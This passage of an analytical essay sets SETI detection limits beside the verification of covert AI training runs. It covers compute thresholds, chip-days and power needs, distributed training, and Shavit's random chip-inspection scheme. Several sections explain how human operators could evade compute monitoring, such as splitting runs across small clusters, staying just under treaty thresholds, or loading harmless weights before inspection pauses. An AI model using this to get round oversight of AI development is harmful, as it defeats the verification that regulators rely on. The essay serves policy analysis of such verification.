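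Their estimate of the number of planets is lower than Zhang's, whose figures imply that 125 million planets will eventually host a civilisation. The silence therefore looks so significant to them because they differ from Zhang in how they infer "no other civilisations" from "no detected signals", not because they estimate a high number of civilisations.

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Rahvar and Rouhani argue that signals from any civilisation that broadcast during that time should, in principle, be reaching us now. This is true only of very long broadcasts, because astronomers see each star as it was at one moment in the past, rather than its whole history. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light-years away transmitted for a century, starting 50,000 years ago. Its signals passed the Earth about 49,000 years ago, and no telescope here will ever detect them.

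Rahvar and Rouhani also weaken the 5,000-year limit by conceding that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are "fully consistent with the Fermi paradox", since several civilisations could exist without ever detecting one another. They list "we have not yet observed it" among the possible explanations and stress that the limit is a constraint under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction.

Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, handles the timing more carefully. In this model the Galaxy is a flat disc with a radius of 50,000 light-years. A civilisation that transmits in all directions for l years fills a ring l light-years wide, which expands at the speed of light. Humans can detect the signal only while the Earth is inside the ring. Averaged over possible positions, the chance of this is P ≈ 0.6 × l / 50,000, provided that l is much smaller than 50,000.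 With N independent signals, the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − P)^N

If each transmission lasts 1,000 years, P is 1.2%, and the probability of a detection is about 50% for 58 signals, 95% for 250 and 99% for 384. Civiletti then applies the Drake equation. If one new transmitting civilisation appears each year, N equals l, so longer transmissions raise both the number of signals and the chance of being inside each ring. The probability of a detection reaches 99% when transmissions last about 630 years (10^2.8). Civiletti infers that there are unlikely to be more than about a thousand communicating civilisations, unless new ones appear much less often than once a year.

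Civiletti's formula probably understates how many signals would reach us. The Drake equation counts civilisations that are transmitting now, but signals from extinct ones are still crossing the Galaxy. *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (Grimaldi, 2023) includes those signals. In its model, the average number of signals crossing the Earth at any moment is the rate at which transmissions begin multiplied by their average duration, which equals N. If 630 civilisations are transmitting at any time, about 630 signals should be arriving, whereas Civiletti's formula gives about five. So if humans could detect every signal that arrived, detecting none would limit N to at most 3 at 95% confidence. That is close to the limit of one that Rahvar and Rouhani used, and on their other assumptions it would allow average lifetimes of up to 15,000 years.

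### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Nearly all the difference between a limit of 3 civilisations and a number like 12,500 comes from assumptions about what humans can detect. Civiletti assumes that civilisations transmit continuously in all directions and that astronomers can detect signals of any strength, while Zhang assumes rare, narrow flashes. Civiletti lists continuous transmission and unlimited sensitivity among the model's limitations, and calls the argument "far from dispositive".

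Relaxing them raises the limit on N. If astronomers would have noticed only one in a thousand of the continuous signals crossing the Earth, the limit rises from 3 to 3,000. For the silence to be compatible with 12,500 civilisations at 95% confidence, astronomers must have been able to notice fewer than about one in 4,000. This seems plausible, given a 2018 estimate, which Grimaldi cites, that the fraction searched so far is similar to a small swimming pool's share of the water in the Earth's oceans.

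Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers almost the same galaxy as Civiletti. One new civilisation appears each year and lasts 1,000 years on average, so about 1,000 exist at any time. Civiletti's formula gives a detection probability above 99.99% in this case, but Crawford finds the case compatible with the lack of detections, because the nearest civilisation would probably be thousands of light-years away and its signals might be too faint for existing searches.

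A limit on how far away humans can detect signals can by itself reverse the conclusion. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) add such a limit but still assume continuous signals that spread in all directions. In their worked example, the chance that a signal would have reached us in the past 65 years is 0.2% for a detection radius of 100 light-years, 5.5% for 300 and 23% for 500. They then fix the radius at 500 light-years and draw most of the other quantities at random from wide ranges. When civilisations take about as long to appear as on Earth, the median chance is below 3.4%.

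The median depends on the ranges they chose, so it isn't an estimate of the real probability. In the worked example, reducing the risk that intelligent life dies out raised their upper bound on the probability to 100%. Still, their results support Zhang's view that silence can be unsurprising, without assuming that signals are rare flashes.

Another possible explanation for the silence is that no signal has crossed the Earth since searches began, which could be true even if civilisations are not extremely rare. Better telescopes would then have made no difference. Grimaldi calculates that if transmissions begin at a rate of Γ a year across the Galaxy, the chance that none newly reaches us in 60 years is e^(−60Γ). This gives a 95% upper limit of one to five new transmissions a century in the whole Galaxy, depending on how common one thought they were beforehand. If half of them were narrow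 beams pointing in random directions, the limit would double. Grimaldi emphasises that nobody knows whether any signal has crossed the Earth since searches began.

If alien signals have been reaching Earth, astronomers have missed them. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, gives reasons for caution about whether a better search would then soon succeed. For a 95% chance that a long-lasting signal from within about 1,000 light-years is detectable today, humans would have to have missed roughly 10,000 such signals in 65 years, or about one every two days. If they missed fewer than one a year, a search would have to reach beyond about 12,000 light-years for the same chance. Even then, Grimaldi expects only a few detectable signals in the entire Galaxy.

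## How much of the radio search space has been covered

The silence is more surprising the more thoroughly astronomers have searched. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) modelled the search space as a haystack with one dimension for each way signals can differ. They calculated that the main radio surveys had examined a fraction of it comparable to a small swimming pool's share of the oceans.

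### The dimensions of the haystack

Wright and colleagues count nine dimensions in the search space. Three give the transmitter's position in space. The others are the telescope's sensitivity and the signal's central frequency, bandwidth (the range of frequencies it covers), repetition period, polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) and modulation. Modulation covers any other differences in the signal's form, such as a rapidly drifting frequency. Because it isn't a single scale, they set it aside and assume a signal of constant strength whose frequency drifts only slightly. A telescope could record a signal of some other form without the software recognising it.

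Signals can always be fainter, more distant or less frequent, so the haystack has no natural limits and they had to choose some. They included the whole sky out to 10,000 parsecs, roughly the distance to the centre of the Galaxy, and transmitters at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo. That radar used only about a megawatt, but within its narrow beam it was as bright as a transmitter sending roughly 10¹³ watts in all directions. Astronomers usually state a transmitter's power as this all-directions equivalent, and the figures below follow that convention.

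The volume of the whole haystack is

V = (4πΩd⁵ / 5P) × B × F × T

where Ω is the area of sky, d the greatest distance, P the lowest power, B the widest bandwidth, F the range of frequencies and T the longest repetition period. Distance enters to the fifth power because the volume of space grows with its cube, and the sensitivity needed to detect a given transmitter grows with its square. To find the volume a survey has searched, they add up its sensitivity over the directions, distances, frequencies and bandwidths it covered, then multiply by the time spent on each target. A survey gets no credit for detecting nearby transmitters weaker than the chosen minimum.

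Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI programme that started in 2016, had by then published a search of 692 nearby stars. The shares in the last column follow from the figures that Wright and colleagues give for it:

| Dimension | Range in the haystack | Breakthrough Listen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whole sky | 10.6 square degrees | 0.026% |
| Frequency | 10 MHz to 115 GHz | 1.1 to 1.9 GHz | 0.7% |
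| Repetition period | Continuous to one year | Up to five minutes | 0.001% |
| Polarisation | All | All | 100% |
| Sensitivity, distance and bandwidth together | At least 10¹³ watts, up to 10,000 parsecs, up to 20 MHz wide | Varies with distance and bandwidth | 0.000002% |

The last share is so small mainly because of the distant transmitters. At the far edge of the haystack, the survey would have detected even a very narrow signal only if its transmitter was about 55,000 times as powerful as the minimum.

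Multiplying the shares gives about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. All the searches that Wright and colleagues list add up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, the same fraction as some 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans. Two surveys with the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia account for five-sixths of this total after only a few hours of observing, because the telescope covers hundreds of square degrees at once.

The total searched has grown since 2018. Grimaldi cites an estimate that Breakthrough Listen has explored far more of the search space than all searches of the previous fifty years combined. Even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only 800,000 litres, about a third of an Olympic swimming pool.

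### Signals that come and go

Wright and colleagues measure coverage of the repetition period by the total time a telescope has spent on a target. A single five-minute visit covers continuous signals and those that typically repeat within five minutes. Covering signals that repeat within a day takes 288 such visits, or 24 hours in total, and covering signals that repeat once a year takes about 105,000 visits.

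Coverage in this sense does not guarantee a detection. If a brief signal arrives at random times, once a day on average, 24 hours of observation would still miss it 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes three days of observation, or 864 five-minute visits. If the signal instead repeats exactly once a day, a full day of continuous observation would catch it, but visits at the same hour every day might never do so. A training run that lasts for months is more like a continuous signal, so a five-minute window of power data from a data centre is less likely to fall during a pause.

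Breakthrough Listen observed most of its stars three times, but accepted a signal only if it was present in all three observations. It would have rejected a real signal that was present in only one, so Wright and colleagues count five minutes of observation per star rather than fifteen.

The Wow! signal is the best-known signal that was never detected again. The Big Ear telescope at Ohio State University recorded it on 15 August 1977, and it is named after the comment that Jerry Ehman, a volunteer, wrote on the printout. The telescope's two receivers each viewed the same spot for 72 seconds, about three minutes apart. The signal lasted for all of one viewing and was absent from the other, which suggests that it switched on or off between them.

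*Could the "Wow" signal have originated from a stochastic repeating beacon?* (Kipping and Gray, 2022) examines whether the signal came from a transmitter that repeats at random. Big Ear made 90 usable visits to that part of the sky over about seven years, each with two 72-second looks, for a total of 3.6 hours. Later searches with three other telescopes added 192 hours, or eight days, and found nothing. With no detection in those eight days, a random repeater could send at most 3/8 of a signal a day on average, or one every 2.7 days, at 95% confidence.

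But if the signals are much rarer than that, Big Ear was unlikely to have caught one in so little time. Weighing both considerations, Kipping and Gray found that the best fit was an 11-minute signal about every eight days. Even then, the chance of exactly one detection by Big Ear and none afterwards is only 1.8%. They don't consider this low enough to reject the idea, and estimate that rejecting it would take another 62 days of observation. Strictly periodic signals are easier to test, and earlier work had already excluded almost all periods shorter than 40 hours.

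In *Arecibo Wow! II*, Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues (2025) revised the Wow! signal's position, frequency and strength using the original printouts. They favour a natural origin rather than a transmitter, because small, cold clouds of hydrogen can produce similar signals.

According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), radio searches could rule out periodic signals only by watching their targets continuously. This is true if every possible period must be excluded, but eight days of observation, spread over several years, were enough to exclude frequent repetition of the Wow! signal.

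### Why the fraction is not a probability

The figure 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ would be the chance that these searches together would have found an existing signal if there were a single needle, equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack. But most of this haystack is empty space between the stars, where nobody has a particular reason to expect a transmitter. Because of the fifth power, half of its volume lies more than 8,700 parsecs away.

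The meaning of "equally likely" also depends on the frequency scale. Breakthrough Listen covered 0.7% of the frequencies if every gigahertz counts equally, but 5.8% if every doubling of frequency counts equally, as in another common measure of SETI surveys. No astronomical evidence shows which scale better describes how alien transmitters would be distributed.

*Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026), which describes a search for transmitters on an interstellar comet, explicitly assumes that a transmitter is equally likely to use any frequency from 1 to 12 GHz in order to convert frequency coverage into a probability. Under this assumption, a receiver that covers one gigahertz of the range has a 9% chance of being tuned to the right frequency. With Wright and colleagues' range, the chance would be 0.9%.

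Wright and colleagues stress that their numbers are very sensitive to the boundaries of the search space. Suppose the space is narrowed to signals from within 1,000 parsecs that repeat within five minutes and fit in one of Breakthrough Listen's frequency channels. The survey's fraction then rises more than ten-billion-fold, to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, with no extra observing. They also stress that coverage of some subsets, such as permanent transmissions from nearby stars, is many orders of magnitude higher.

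If one treated the fraction as a probability, the searches would have ruled out almost nothing. An average of three detections would require 5 × 10¹⁷ needles, or about two million for every star in the Galaxy.

Astronomers can also improve their chances by guessing where and when a signal is likely. In *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) reason that a sender trying to save energy might transmit only occasionally and in a narrow beam. An ordinary survey would probably miss such a signal, and no programme yet watches the whole radio sky all the time. They therefore point the Allen Telescope Array in California directly away from the Sun, where observers would see the Earth crossing the Sun's face and might think this an obvious time to send us a message.

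Two earlier large surveys probably spent only about 0.0004% of their time looking at this point. Sheikh and colleagues found nothing in their first three nights. If they have guessed the senders' reasoning correctly, the full survey could have a good chance of success while covering very little of the search space. Otherwise, its chance will be much lower.

### Limits that are complete within their bounds

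A survey that covers a tiny fraction of the whole search space can still cover a small part of it completely. Wright and colleagues describe how Breakthrough Listen had completely searched for narrowband transmitters near 692 stars, with a power of at least 5.2 × 10¹² watts, whose signals were arriving continuously between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz when the telescope was looking. The survey found none, so the rule of three implies that fewer than about 0.43% of similar stars have such a transmitter.

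The same data set a much weaker limit on a network of one-megawatt transmitters that radiate in all directions and are scattered evenly through space. Wright and colleagues calculate that the survey excludes such a network only if the transmitters are less than about 0.27 parsecs apart on average, a fifth of the distance to the nearest star.

"Completely" also assumes that the software detects every signal strong enough to be detected. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) tested this by adding 10,000 artificial signals to the data. His group's software found 94% of them. When he imitated the settings of another widely used system, the search found only 6% to 25% of the signals with drifting frequencies, depending on how fast they drifted. If Breakthrough Listen's software had found only 25% of signals, the project's limit would be 1.7% of stars instead of 0.43%.

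Margot includes this efficiency in the formula for the upper limit:

f = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (η × D)

Here f is the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the fraction of stars that have a detectable transmitter, n is the number of stars observed, η is the software's efficiency, and D is the fraction of time that the transmitter points at Earth. When η and D both equal 1, the formula is roughly the rule of three.

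Over ten years, Margot's group recorded more than 70,000 stars with the Green Bank Telescope and attributed all 100 million or so candidate signals to human technology. Fewer than 0.0063% of stars within 20,000 light-years, or one in 16,000, therefore have a transmitter that the search could detect. Such a transmitter would need a power of more than 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, over 2,000 times that of the Arecibo radar, and would have to point at Earth continuously. If transmitters pointed at Earth only 1% of the time, the limit would rise to 0.63%.

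This search looked for signals only a few hertz wide, but much modern radio technology spreads its power over a far wider band. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) points out that ordinary sky surveys can pick up strong broadband signals. Within 200 parsecs, these surveys have probably covered more combinations of position and wavelength than all dedicated SETI programmes. However, it is premature to use them to set a limit on nearby civilisations, according to the paper, because most radio frequencies remain unsurveyed.

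Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, set a limit on how many stars have transmitters, but only for steady ones between 2 and 4 GHz. He used repeated images from a survey that began in 2017. Many small stars emit natural radio flares that could pass for a transmitter, so he based the limit on about 33,000 stars where a detection at any brightness would be suspicious. Croft found one steady source beside these stars, against 1.3 expected by chance. He allowed for it being real, which raises the upper limit on the expected number of detections from 3 to 4.7. Fewer than 0.015% of these stars therefore have a steady transmitter brighter than a billion watts per hertz. This is about 2.5 million times the Earth's own radio leakage, so the search would have missed a civilisation like ours around any of them.

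Making a search more sensitive to steady signals can reduce its coverage of short-lived ones. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports a search that would have detected transmitters of about 10¹⁴ watts at 10 parsecs and 10¹⁶ watts at 100 parsecs. With exposures a hundred times longer, the search could detect steady transmitters a tenth as powerful, but the longer exposures would dilute short-lived signals by averaging them with long stretches of noise.

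### Assuming that nothing was missed

Grimaldi's limit of one to five new transmissions a century across the Galaxy assumes that no signal has crossed the Earth for sixty years, so it does not depend on how much of the search space has been covered. The figure of five comes from treating all emission rates as equally likely beforehand, which gives 3/60, or 0.05 a year. The figure of one comes from treating each tenfold range of rates as equally likely, which gives more weight to rare transmissions.

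The limit doesn't depend on how long transmissions last, which is useful because their duration is unknown. On the same assumptions, Grimaldi finds that the median wait until a signal next reaches Earth ranges from 60 to 1,800 years. The wait for a detection could be longer, since astronomers might miss that signal.

The limit of five signals a century assumes that none arrived in sixty years, but astronomers know only that they detected none. If they would have noticed only 1% of the signals that arrived, the limit rises to 500 a century. The lower figure is still useful because it is the strictest limit on the emission rate that sixty years without a detection could support, even with perfect coverage.

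### Gray's objection

Gray claims that an incomplete search cannot be evidence of complete absence. He bases this on how little of the search space astronomers had covered when he wrote. Surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 GHz of the spectrum, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 GHz. Frequencies suitable for interstellar signals extend to about 60 GHz. Most surveys also observed each position for only a few minutes, so few would have detected a transmitter that was usually off.

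These gaps are a good reply to the argument Gray opposed, that "they do not exist because we have not received their signals". But the null results still have some value. For example, the observations Gray and Kipping analysed in their work on the Wow! signal were very incomplete, yet they limited how often the signal could be repeating.

First limits are often so weak that they look absurd. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, recalls that a reviewer compared an early neutrino search by the physicist Raymond Davis to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. Davis later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neutrinos. Wright argues that astronomers should publish even weak limits so that others can improve on them.

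Some recent limits are strong. If one star in a thousand within 20,000 light-years had a transmitter of the kind Margot's group looked for, the group should have found about 48. Finding none is overwhelming evidence that such transmitters are rarer than that, even though the search covered almost none of Wright and colleagues' haystack. The result has no bearing on civilisations that never transmit, and Gray is right about those.

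## How large, power-hungry and long a big training run must be

A covert training run is by definition above an agreed size, so it has to occupy a certain number of chips for a certain number of days. An alien transmission has no such minimum and can be as brief and faint as its sender likes.

### Chips multiplied by days

The size of the run fixes the product of the two:

chips × days = total FLOP / FLOP per chip per day

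*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates the chip time and power needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a format that gives up some precision for speed. Chips rarely reach their maximum, so Parshall assumes 40% of it. At that rate, each chip performs about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the run needs 14.6 million chip-days. Parshall also allows about one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server, plus 60% for cooling.

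Parshall uses 740 days as the longest time such a run would usefully take. The shorter runs in this table follow from the same assumptions:

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 740 days | 20,000 | 32 megawatts |
| One year | 40,000 | 64 megawatts |
| 90 days | 162,000 | 260 megawatts |

The total energy is the same in each row, roughly what 53,000 American homes use in a year. A shorter run therefore needs more chips and draws more power while it lasts. An operator who runs the chips for only half of each day needs twice as many to finish in the same time.

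These numbers could easily be off by a factor of two. The operator would need a third fewer chips if they ran at 60% of maximum speed, and about twice as many with 16-bit arithmetic. The most efficient newer chips use roughly half as much power for the same work, but they need liquid cooling. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. That is close to the 90-day figure.

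The same arithmetic turns a null result into a limit on FLOP. Suppose a verifier could show that no undeclared site uses more than 10 megawatts. Such a site could power about 6,250 H100s, which would perform at most 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days. The verifier would have ruled out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at any single hidden site, but not a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The search would not have ruled out a run spread over many sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others over the internet. Together, the sites still need a minimum number of chip-days, and splitting the work raises that minimum because the copies drift apart and small sites have too little memory for the best size of model.

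Splitting a run across many small sites raises the number of chips it needs, but by how much is uncertain. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a 10²⁶ FLOP run on sites of 16 H100s with ordinary broadband. The run needed 4,706 sites, or about 75,000 chips, compared with about 2,000 chips in a single data centre. Parshall modified the simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and found that 298 sites were enough. Both estimates are long extrapolations, since the largest published run using the method Rahman models was about 200 times smaller.

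### Why a run cannot usefully last for decades

An operator with only 1,000 H100s would need 40 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why a developer wouldn't want to train for that long.

Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by some deadline. Buying chips early leaves more time to use them, while buying later gets more computing power for the same money. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run that lasts L years up to the deadline delivers an amount of computation proportional to

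L × e^(−gL)

Delaying the start of a run of length L slightly improves the hardware at the proportional rate g but shortens the run at the proportional rate 1/L. These rates are equal when L = 1/g. A run longer than this would do less computation than one that started later on better chips and ended at the same time.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates are added to that of hardware:

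L = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, g_S that of algorithmic efficiency and g_I that of spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Rahman applies the formula to current rates and to slower ones that might hold under a restrictive agreement:

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
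| Current rates | 1.37× a year | 3× a year | 3.5× a year | 4.5 months |
| Restrictive agreement | 1.06× a year | 1.5× a year | 1.03× a year | 740 days |

The estimated limit on the length of a training run depends on which factors are included. In a later update, Epoch AI left out spending, because developers can now add newly bought chips during a run, and got a median of 8.6 months. It also found that training times for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about 2027.

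A useful training run that starts today should finish in about two years, so a verifier would need to monitor for about two years to cover all of it. The verifier would still have to keep watching after that, since a new run could begin at any time. SETI has no similar estimate of how long to watch, because a civilisation might transmit once a decade or once in ten thousand years.

Inspectors also need to know how short a run can be, because a whole run might fit between two checks. That depends on how many chips the operator has. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On Parshall's assumptions, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in ten days. An inspector who visited once a quarter could easily miss that, so knowing the minimum footprint helps little at the largest declared sites unless monitoring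 is nearly continuous.

### How firm the two-year limit is

The limit on duration comes from incentives and is much less strict than the limit on chip-days. With Rahman's rates for a restrictive agreement, the formula L × e^(−gL), where L is the run's length, has a broad peak. A one-year run delivers 82% as much as a run of the best length, and a four-year run 75%. An operator who cared more about staying hidden than about getting the best model might accept the loss from a longer run to use fewer chips at a time.

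Rahman thinks enforcement would give operators reasons to make runs both shorter and longer. A longer run gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover it, but a shorter one needs more hardware, money and sites. Rahman expects that some operators, including those training the most capable models, would run for as long as the formula allows.

The formula also implies that the better an agreement works at stopping progress, the longer a covert run remains worthwhile, with no limit if progress stops entirely. If algorithms improved by only 10% a year instead of 50%, the longest useful run would be about five and a half years, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would need only 7,300 H100s and 12 megawatts.

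Developers may also not behave as the formula assumes. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the formula against actual training times. A response included in the paper suggests that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantage of a late release. According to that response, a limit of about a year should still roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. A covert operator with no release date to meet may feel less pressure to finish quickly.

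### Where the threshold lies

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about twice as large. The true record in late 2026 may well be higher than Grok 4's, because developers don't always disclose the size of their runs and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year.

Proposed caps on training compute differ by as much as a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four set a threshold. Two would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. Existing laws set milder requirements at similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies its disclosure rules above 10²⁶.

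The strictest of the four is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has these limits:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no training runs, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** training only with prior approval and under monitoring.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP:** no further training of models that already exist.
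- **More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster:** only in declared, monitored data centres.

Operations count in full even if the chips use a low-precision format, so an operator can't get under a limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ operations because they expect models trained with less to be safe with current algorithms, and it leaves some margin for progress. That is slightly less than the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from 2024, and about 1/500 of what Grok 4 used.

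A lower threshold is safer if a verifier can enforce it, but the smallest forbidden run is then much easier to hide. On Parshall's assumptions:

| Threshold | H100s for 740 days | Power | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 | 32 kilowatts | 162 | 260 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 198 | 320 kilowatts | 1,620 | 2.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,980 | 3.2 megawatts | 16,200 | 26 megawatts |
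| 10²⁷ FLOP | 19,800 | 32 megawatts | 162,000 | 260 megawatts |

A covert run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need an industrial facility, but one of 10²⁴ FLOP could use a few racks of servers in an office building, which is why Scher and colleagues would monitor such small clusters. Sixteen H100s running for 740 days would perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold. Two such clusters working together would exceed it, and Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost only $1.6 million. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models is even easier to evade, because a single cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody has to declare, would pass it in about three months.

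### Better algorithms shrink the target

Governments would cap FLOP to prevent models with dangerous abilities, but the number of FLOP needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways this weakens a threshold. Dangerous models may become trainable within the permitted computation, in which case governments must lower the threshold. Such models may also become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

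Barnett cites estimates of the rate that range from 3 to 60 times a year, and some are lower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times, based on a 2024 study. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6 times when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly later models reach an existing level of ability with less computation. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Rahman also work.)

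These rates have very different implications. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and that an operator is willing to train for 740 days. At a constant rate of progress, the number of H100s needed would fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Basis | After one year | After three years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Rahman, under an agreement | 13,000 | 5,900 | 18 years |
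| 1.6× | Gundlach | 12,000 | 4,800 | 15 years |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues, past trend | 6,600 | 730 | 6.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI | 330 | Fewer than 1 | 1.7 years |

So a search that rules out hidden clusters of more than 5,000 H100s might provide useful reassurance for three years or a few months. Limits on alien transmitters don't go out of date this way, because a search that rules out transmitters of a certain power will still rule them out decades later.

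The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's rate applies to abilities that some model already has, so it is the relevant rate for an operator trying to copy an existing model in secret. An operator trying to surpass every existing model might progress much more slowly.

How much a run gains from better algorithms may also depend on its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that most of the gains up to 2023 came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones: a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Progress for small models was therefore far slower than researchers had assumed. If that remains true, operators confined to small hidden clusters will benefit less from new algorithms, which would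 help a verifier. I would not rely on this, because future improvements may not favour large runs.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A verifier might get little warning of another such jump, especially if the operator made the discovery and kept it secret.

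The draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms and let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would last up to thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. As algorithms improve, lowering a threshold keeps the same abilities covered, but every tenfold cut also makes the smallest forbidden run ten times smaller. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

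## Inspecting a random sample of registered chips

A verifier that knows where the chips are still has to find out what they have been computing. Nobody could examine tens of millions of chips every month. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed examining a small random sample instead, and the use of sampling to check AI training largely goes back to this proposal. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.)

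### What the inspectors would read

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds some of them. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days. The firmware copies the weights in memory to the operator's own storage, then computes a hash of them and stores it on the chip. A hash is a short string that anyone who has the weights can recompute. It doesn't reveal the weights, and in practice no other weights give the same string. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights before each pause.

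The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and copies of the weights saved during training. It regularly sends the verifier the hashes from its chips and hashes of the matching transcripts. An operator hiding a run would leave the chips it used out of these reports, and the inspections are meant to catch this.

Each month the verifier picks chips at random from a register of every chip and its owner. An inspector goes to the data centre, or the operator sends the chip to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator must then produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Transcripts contain trade secrets, so the two sides check them on a small group of computers that both trust, with no connection to the outside world. These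 computers repeat a few segments of the training and compare the results with the stored weights.

Shavit wants physical inspections because someone with unlimited access to a chip can generally defeat its security. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide, so signs of tampering also count as a detection. Random inspections have a precedent in arms control, where Russia has allowed American inspectors to make them on its missiles.

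### How many chips to inspect

The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected per monitoring period | 5 |
| p | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
| H | Limit on the size of a run, in FLOP | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| a | FLOP per chip per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
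| T | Days the operator spends on the forbidden part of the run | 365 |
| C | Chips on the register | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of records per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |

A record from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit, H. The formula therefore applies to a run that reaches 2H FLOP, of which only the second H FLOP are forbidden. To be equally sure of catching runs that total 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to set H at half that, which would double the number of inspections.

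The example is one row of Shavit's table, a projection for a model with a trillion weights. An H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The forbidden part of the run then takes 1.47 million chip-days, or 4,030 chips for a year, which is 4.03% of the register. A chip that makes a record every ten days on average has a 95% chance of making at least one in 30 days. So each inspection has a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and with five inspections a month, or 60 a year, the expected number of detections is

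μ = 60 × 0.0403 × 0.95 = 2.3

This is the threshold for 90% confidence, so if a year of inspections finds nothing, the verifier can exclude a run of this kind on the registered chips. Raising the chance of detection to 99% takes about 118 inspections.

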